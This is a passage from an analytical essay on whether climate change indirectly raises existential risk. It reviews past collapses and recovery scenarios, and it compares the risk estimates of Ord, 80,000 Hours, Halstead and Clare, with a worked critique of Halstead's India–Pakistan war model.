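The two results are compatible if the circulation weakens this century and largely shuts down in the next. Part of the disagreement is about how weak a current must be to count as collapsed. The later date gives people more time to prepare, but a shutdown could last for centuries. It would also be harder to manage than one bad harvest because the rains would fail year after year. Famine and conflict would be serious possibilities in South Asia, where two countries have nuclear weapons. But much of the world's farmland lies outside the monsoon regions and the North Atlantic's shores, so the shutdown alone would not end farming or civilization.

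### What past societies show

Droughts and cold spells coincided with the fall of many earlier states, including the Akkadian Empire in Mesopotamia and the Classic Maya cities. These changes in climate were often small compared with the warming expected this century. But similar shocks did not always cause collapse. Kemp gives the example of Caracol, a Maya city that came through one drought with few signs of trouble but fell into a lasting crisis during a similar one later, by which time war and inequality had divided the city.

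Caracol suggests that the state of a society can matter as much as the size of the shock. It provides little evidence of how often climate causes collapse, because archaeologists have more reason to study a drought that ended a kingdom than one that people survived. Richards and colleagues found no statistical comparison of climate with other causes across these cases.

The old collapses were also regional. Maya people still live in Central America, and other states grew while the Maya cities emptied. Today's societies, unlike the Maya, can bring food from the other side of the world, but they also depend on supplies that a distant government can cut off. The historical record supports the idea that climate can help break a fragile state, but it contains no collapse from which humanity as a whole failed to recover.

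### What would stop people from rebuilding?

Even 4 billion deaths would leave about as many people as lived in the mid-1970s. If 99% of humanity died, about 80 million people would remain, far more than were alive when farming began. For a collapse to be permanent, something would have to keep the survivors and all their descendants from rebuilding. They might be too few and scattered to sustain themselves, lose essential knowledge, run short of usable energy, or be unable to grow crops reliably.

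Extreme warming would make recovery from a nuclear war or pandemic harder, as Halstead accepts. Survivors in the hottest regions might have to move before they could farm. Erratic weather may be a greater obstacle than heat. Richerson and colleagues theorize that farming was impossible during the last ice age partly because the climate varied too much from year to year. At 3°C or 4°C of warming, however, large areas would remain well within the limits of today's crops.

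Kemp describes a harsher scenario. By 2075 the world is 4°C warmer, and governments spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool it. A nuclear war stops the spraying. The particles soon fall out of the atmosphere, and after the nuclear winter, the warming they had masked arrives within decades. The survivors also face new diseases and an escaped smallpox strain. They can't rebuild industry because earlier generations have used up the easily reached fossil fuels, and humanity eventually dies out.

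Kemp offers this as a speculative illustration, and it requires many things to go wrong together, though some of them are related. A world that burned enough coal to become extremely hot would have less left for the survivors, so extreme heat and a fuel shortage would tend to occur together, while a world that moved to clean energy early would be cooler and still have its coal. The sudden end of the spraying is the most plausible part of the story, because a collapse would cut emissions, and warming would roughly level off if no spraying had stopped. But governments would first have to mask several degrees of warming by spraying, which none has yet done.

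Warming might also help the survivors of a nuclear war at first. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the planet, and most of the deaths in a large war could come from the resulting famine. If the world had already warmed by 3°C, a nuclear winter that cooled it by 8°C would leave it 5°C below the pre-industrial temperature instead of 8°C. Fewer places would freeze in summer, and more food would survive. The benefit could be proportionately larger after a smaller war, such as one between India and Pakistan, which might cool the world by only 1°C or 2°C.

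The offset is real but limited. Extra carbon dioxide cannot replace lost sunlight and would not reliably restore lost rain. Farmers would also have adapted to the warmer climate by then, planting heat-loving varieties and farming further north, and a sudden frost would destroy those crops too. The benefit would not apply after a pandemic, which does not cool the climate. Most of the smoke would clear within about a decade, while much of the warming would last for thousands of years.

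## How large is the indirect risk, and how were the estimates made?

Published estimates of the indirect risk range from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100. Some of this thousandfold gap reflects real disagreement, but the estimates also measure different things.

Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 for climate change leaves out most of the indirect risk. He told Wiblin and colleagues that it comes mainly from the chance of a direct mechanism nobody has thought of. He cited nuclear winter as a precedent, since scientists did not think of it until the early 1980s, almost four decades after the first bombs. He gave a separate, "very rough" guess of 0.1% to 1% for climate change as a risk factor. He called this a bit bigger than his direct figure, so he evidently meant percentage points of existential risk, not a share of the total.

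Ord reasoned that warming strains relations between states and uses up money and goodwill they need for other dangers. He suggested this strain might raise the biggest risks, such as AI and engineered pandemics, by about a tenth. He puts those two at roughly 10% and 3% over the century, so a rise of a tenth would account for about 1.2 percentage points of their combined risk, slightly more than the top of his range. A rise of a hundredth would account for 0.13 points, near the bottom of the range, and nobody has measured which fraction is closer to the truth.

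In 2024 Ord said that climate risk had fallen, because he expected less warming, and that nuclear risk had risen. He gave no new number for climate risk, since he had rounded his old estimates to about the nearest factor of ten and none had changed that much. The indirect risk could have moved either way, because there will probably be less warming than once expected, but it will strain a more hostile world.

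80,000 Hours' *Climate change*, a profile by a careers-advice organisation, puts the chance that warming directly causes extinction below 1 in 1,000,000, and its indirect contribution through other threats at something like 1 in 10,000. An earlier version gave 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The old version multiplied the direct figure by 10 to get the indirect one, and the new version multiplies it by 100. This method is weak because nothing determines the ratio between the two risks. A drought that could never threaten the species might still help to start a war. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the profile, also gives better reasons for a low estimate. He argues that each scenario requires many rare steps, and that even a large catastrophe is far from an existential one, though he accepts that there may be many such scenarios.

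Unlike the others, Halstead built a model. His best guess for the indirect risk is 1 in 100,000, and his pessimistic estimate is 1 in 1,000. Because the model estimates the risk that climate change poses through great-power war, its results depend on how dangerous such a war would be.

Ord thinks that removing any chance of great-power war would cut total existential risk by about a tenth. He puts the total at 1 in 6, so the cut would be about 1 in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. His estimate includes the effects of the arms races and failed cooperation that come with the threat of war. Stephen Clare, in 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict*, estimates only the damage that war itself would do to humanity's long-term future, and puts it at 0.05% to 2% this century.

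Clare's range is wide because he used two methods that gave very different results. The first relies on a statistical curve that the political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted to the sizes of past wars. It implies that any given war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of killing everyone, so fifty wars in a century would carry a 1.5% risk of extinction. Clare thinks this is too high, since it extrapolates to a war over a hundred times larger than the Second World War. For the second method, he added up rough guesses of the risk from nuclear, biological and other weapons, and got only 0.025%. He settled on 0.025% to 1% for extinction, then doubled it to allow for other lasting damage, such as a victorious dictatorship entrenching itself.

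| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, climate | Existential catastrophe from warming itself | Next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 | Judgement, mainly about unknown mechanisms |
| Ord, climate as a risk factor | Existential risk that warming adds to other dangers | Next 100 years | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Rough guess |
| 80,000 Hours, climate | Extinction through other threats | Not stated | About 1 in 10,000 | Multiple of the direct risk |
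| Halstead, climate | Existential catastrophe through great-power war | This century | 1 in 100,000 (pessimistic: 1 in 1,000) | Model |
| Ord, great-power war | All existential risk that would vanish without it | Next 100 years | About 1 in 60 | Judgement |
| Clare, great-power war | Lasting damage directly from war | This century | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 50 | Past wars and guesses for each weapon |

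### How Halstead's model works

Halstead assumes that all of the risk comes from two rivalries, India–Pakistan and India–China. He also assumes that a war would do most of its existential damage through AI, engineered pathogens and technologies nobody has foreseen. For one rivalry, the core of the calculation is

risk = war-related existential risk × the rivalry's share of it × civil conflict's share of that rivalry's war risk × climate's share of civil conflict

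In the pessimistic version, climate change accounts for a third of the risk of civil conflict in India and Pakistan, and civil conflict accounts for 20% of the risk of war between them, so climate change accounts for about 6.7% of that war risk. Halstead attributes 10% of the danger that great-power war adds through AI to the India–Pakistan rivalry, along with 30% of what it adds through pathogens and 20% of what it adds through other technologies.

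If war-related existential risk is 1% to 2%, a range around Ord's 1 in 60, then the 10% share and the lower risk give 0.067 × 0.10 × 0.01, or about 1 in 15,000. The 30% share and the higher risk give about 1 in 2,500. Weighting the three shares by Ord's estimates for AI, pathogens and unforeseen technologies attributes about 16% of the danger to the rivalry, which gives roughly 1 in 6,000.

This is an illustration, not Halstead's own result, because his spreadsheet has further inputs. His pessimistic total is about six times higher. The inputs above would give that total only if war-related risk were nearly 10%, so either he assumed that war is far more dangerous than Ord thinks or the India–China route adds a lot.

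The illustration also shows how sensitive such a model is to its inputs. Cutting any three of them to 40% of their pessimistic values would lower the result from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 90,000, close to Halstead's best guess. Few people could say with confidence whether civil conflict accounts for 20% or 8% of the risk of an India–Pakistan war.

Of the listed inputs, the danger of war itself changes the result most. Across Clare's range for that danger, the result varies from 1 in 190,000 to 1 in 4,800. The low end is too low because Clare leaves out the breakdown of cooperation that Halstead's model is meant to capture. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report*, a study for donors, found that most of the long-term risk comes from that breakdown and from emerging technologies.

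Climate's share of civil conflict is easier to check, and the figure of one third is indeed pessimistic. It means that warming makes civil conflict 50% more common, which is about what the 2015 meta-analysis implied for 4σ of warming. The newer estimate of 5% per σ gives a share of 9% to 18% after 2σ to 4σ of warming, which lowers the result to between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 11,000.

### Do civil wars lead to wars between states?

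The 20% share for civil conflict looks less pessimistic. Halstead cites a study by Kristian Gleditsch and colleagues, which found that a civil war in one of two countries raises the chance of a military dispute between them by 50% to 80%. If India or Pakistan had a civil conflict half the time, civil conflict would account for 20% to 29% of the disputes between them. India has had some insurgency in almost every recent year, which would raise the share above a third.

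But most disputes fall short of war, and a dispute can be just a threat. Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder found a strong link between civil wars and wars between states from 1816 to 1992, though it did not extend to world wars. Stephen Walt examined nine violent revolutions, and six led to war within five years.

Outside powers often turn a civil war into an international one by taking sides. In Syria, the United States and Russia backed opposing forces, and American commandos destroyed a unit of Russian mercenaries. Even then, Halstead notes, the risk of open war between the two states seemed small. Great powers drawn into a civil war can still work hard to avoid fighting each other.

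Climate change could also lead to conflict by driving refugees across borders. Idean Salehyan estimated that 100,000 refugees crossing a border raise the chance of a dispute between the two states by about one percentage point, from a baseline of 1.2%. Refugees from what is now Bangladesh helped bring about the India–Pakistan war of 1971, but they were fleeing an army rather than a flood or drought.

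Economic distress is a weaker link between climate change and war. Joshua Goldstein's study of wars from 1495 to 1975 found that the most severe ones tended to come during economic upswings, perhaps because governments could afford them. Estimates of the economic damage from climate change also vary widely. At 2.5°C of warming, the estimates Halstead compares put India's income per person in 2100 between 4% and 50% lower than it would otherwise be. Pakistan's losses are similar to India's in each model, so even the worst case would do little to change the balance of power between the two countries.

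### Could warming affect the largest rivalries?

In his model, Halstead gives climate change no role in a war between the United States and China or Russia. He argues that the main sources of US–China rivalry are Taiwan and China's rise towards parity with the United States. In his view, warming has almost nothing to do with the dispute over Taiwan, and it would affect China's rise towards parity only if it hurt one economy much more than the other. Even a pessimistic study finds small effects on both economies at 4°C. He attributes the danger between the United States and Russia to NATO's expansion or to Russian nationalism, and sees no important role for climate in either.

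These are good reasons to think the effect is small, but the model's estimate depends on it being extremely small. In the illustration, India–Pakistan accounts for about 16% of the war-related risk, and warming causes 6.7% of that. If warming caused just over 1% of the danger from all the other rivalries, the total would double. No evidence can distinguish 1% from zero. For the total to reach 1 in 1,000, warming would have to cause about 6% of that danger, which is much harder to believe.

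80,000 Hours suggests that warming could lead to a great-power war if it significantly changed the fortunes of a major state. The economic models are evidence against such a change, but a government that wrongly expected warming to cripple it, or to strengthen its rival, might still act on that fear. Halstead lists misperception among the main causes of war.

A dispute over solar geoengineering, such as the spraying in Kemp's scenario, is more plausible. If one great power began spraying particles and another then suffered a drought, the second might blame the first, and neither could easily prove its case. This could bring the United States and China into conflict without a civil war happening first. Such a conflict would be over the response to warming, so it is part of the indirect risk, but Halstead's model leaves it out.

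International tension also damages climate policy. In 2022, for example, China broke off climate talks with the United States over Taiwan. Historical links between climate and international tension will therefore partly reflect this effect.

### Does the Indus treaty show that states cooperate over water?

Halstead considers water a weak cause of war. He cites research by Aaron Wolf and colleagues, who found only one recorded war fought outright over water, between two Mesopotamian cities 4,500 years ago. They also found more than 3,600 water treaties signed between 805 and 1984. The commission that manages the Indus for India and Pakistan survived two wars between them.

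That record has been less reassuring since April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir and India responded by suspending the Indus Waters Treaty. Pakistan said it would treat any attempt to stop or divert its water as an act of war. The two countries fought for four days in May, and the ceasefire did not restore the treaty.

Halstead's main point still holds, because a terrorist attack set off the crisis, not a water shortage. India also lacks the dams to hold back most of the flow. But the suspension shows that a country can use an old water agreement to put pressure on another in a dispute about something else. In a future drought, Pakistan could blame India for low rivers caused by the weather, and the two countries would have less shared data to settle the matter.

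Wolf also quotes an Israeli military analyst who estimated that a week of fighting costs as much as five desalination plants. Desalination is a realistic alternative to fighting over a city's drinking water, but Pakistan's farms need far more water than anyone could afford to desalinate.

A water dispute could lead to war without any civil conflict, and Halstead's chain doesn't include that route. If warming added 5% (an invented number) to the India–Pakistan war risk in this way, the total climate share would rise from 6.7% to 11.7%, and the illustrative result would rise from 1 in 6,000 to about 1 in 3,300. That would be a substantial correction, but the result would still be well below his pessimistic total.

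### What do critics say the model leaves out?

The most damaging objection is that Halstead's estimate leaves out part of the indirect risk. In the chapter on conflict, he gives 1 in 100,000 as the risk that climate change leads to existential catastrophe through great-power war. In his summary, he gives the same number for the indirect risk as a whole. He also says that extreme warming would make it harder to recover from a collapse, and that political upheaval can worsen other global dangers, but the model does not count either effect unless a great-power war comes first. The figure is best read as an estimate for the war route alone, and the full indirect risk must be higher, though nobody knows by how much.

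When Halstead's report came out, critics also complained that it barely discussed cascading risks, in which one failure sets off others, and cited little of the research on them. Halstead replied that he had addressed the substance of that research in several places, that *Climate Endgame* had appeared too late to include, and that discussing cascades explicitly would not change his conclusions. He added that every risk is either direct or indirect, so an analysis that covers both leaves none out.

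The last reply is correct about the categories, but a complete list of routes can still give the wrong total if the routes make each other worse. His critics have not shown how large such effects would be.

Ord explained to Wiblin and colleagues why it is hard to get a large risk estimate by combining disasters. Two independent events that each have a 1 in 100 chance have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of both happening. Ord puts the risk of extinction from a natural pandemic at 1 in 10,000. If there were a 1 in 20 chance of extreme warming, and it made such an extinction ten times likelier, warming would add only about 1 in 22,000 to the risk. Warming would add more if it worsened a danger that is already large. With the same 1 in 20 chance, raising a 3% risk from engineered pandemics by half would add about 1 in 1,300. The critics' case is therefore stronger when it relies on warming making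 the largest threats slightly worse than when it relies on several rare disasters coinciding.

Unknown mechanisms are another source of doubt. 80,000 Hours is reassured by the IPCC's view that unknown factors should not much change its assessment. In the EA Forum discussion of *Climate change*, one commenter pointed out that the IPCC was talking only about climate sensitivity. The IPCC's confidence about how much the planet will warm is little evidence of how governments will behave when it does.

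Halstead himself raised the problem of false precision. He warned that even a poor model can anchor readers, and that there is almost no research on many of the inputs. He built one anyway because people who refuse to use numbers still make judgements about what matters, and numbers show where they disagree. The India–Pakistan calculation supports his view, since it turns a vague dispute about climate and war into a few questions that someone could study, though few people have done so. A reader of the online discussion of *Climate Change & Longtermism* found that almost none of the roughly 60 comments engaged with the report's technical content, and suggested that someone spend one to three months looking for flaws in it.

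### Is it better to work on great-power relations directly?

Halstead also argues that someone who wants to prevent a great-power war should work on relations between the great powers rather than on climate change. His argument does not depend on his exact estimate. Even with his pessimistic inputs, the India–Pakistan chain accounts for only about 1% of war-related existential risk, so diplomacy that cut the existential risk from great-power war by 1% would do about as much good by this measure as removing warming's whole contribution through that chain.

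The gap in funding strengthens his case. 80,000 Hours estimates climate spending at more than $640 billion a year, compared with about $1 billion for preventing catastrophic pandemics, so an extra person or dollar probably achieves less on climate. In *Updates to our problem rankings of factory farming, climate change, and more* (2024), the organisation moved climate change off its list of the most pressing problems and placed it alongside global health.

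The argument is about where to put additional effort, and Halstead does not want society to spend less on climate. The argument holds only if the indirect risk is small. If the risk were 1%, Ord's upper guess, warming would be almost as large a source of existential risk as great-power war, and the case for working on something else would depend mostly on how much money climate already receives.

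Diplomacy may not be the best alternative either. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people in American government, think tanks and universities already work on the most relevant problems, and he says experts disagree about which policies prevent war. His rough guess is that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific danger, such as an engineered pandemic, by the same proportion. Lower tension would reduce several dangers at once, but he thinks most people would do more good by working on one of those dangers directly.
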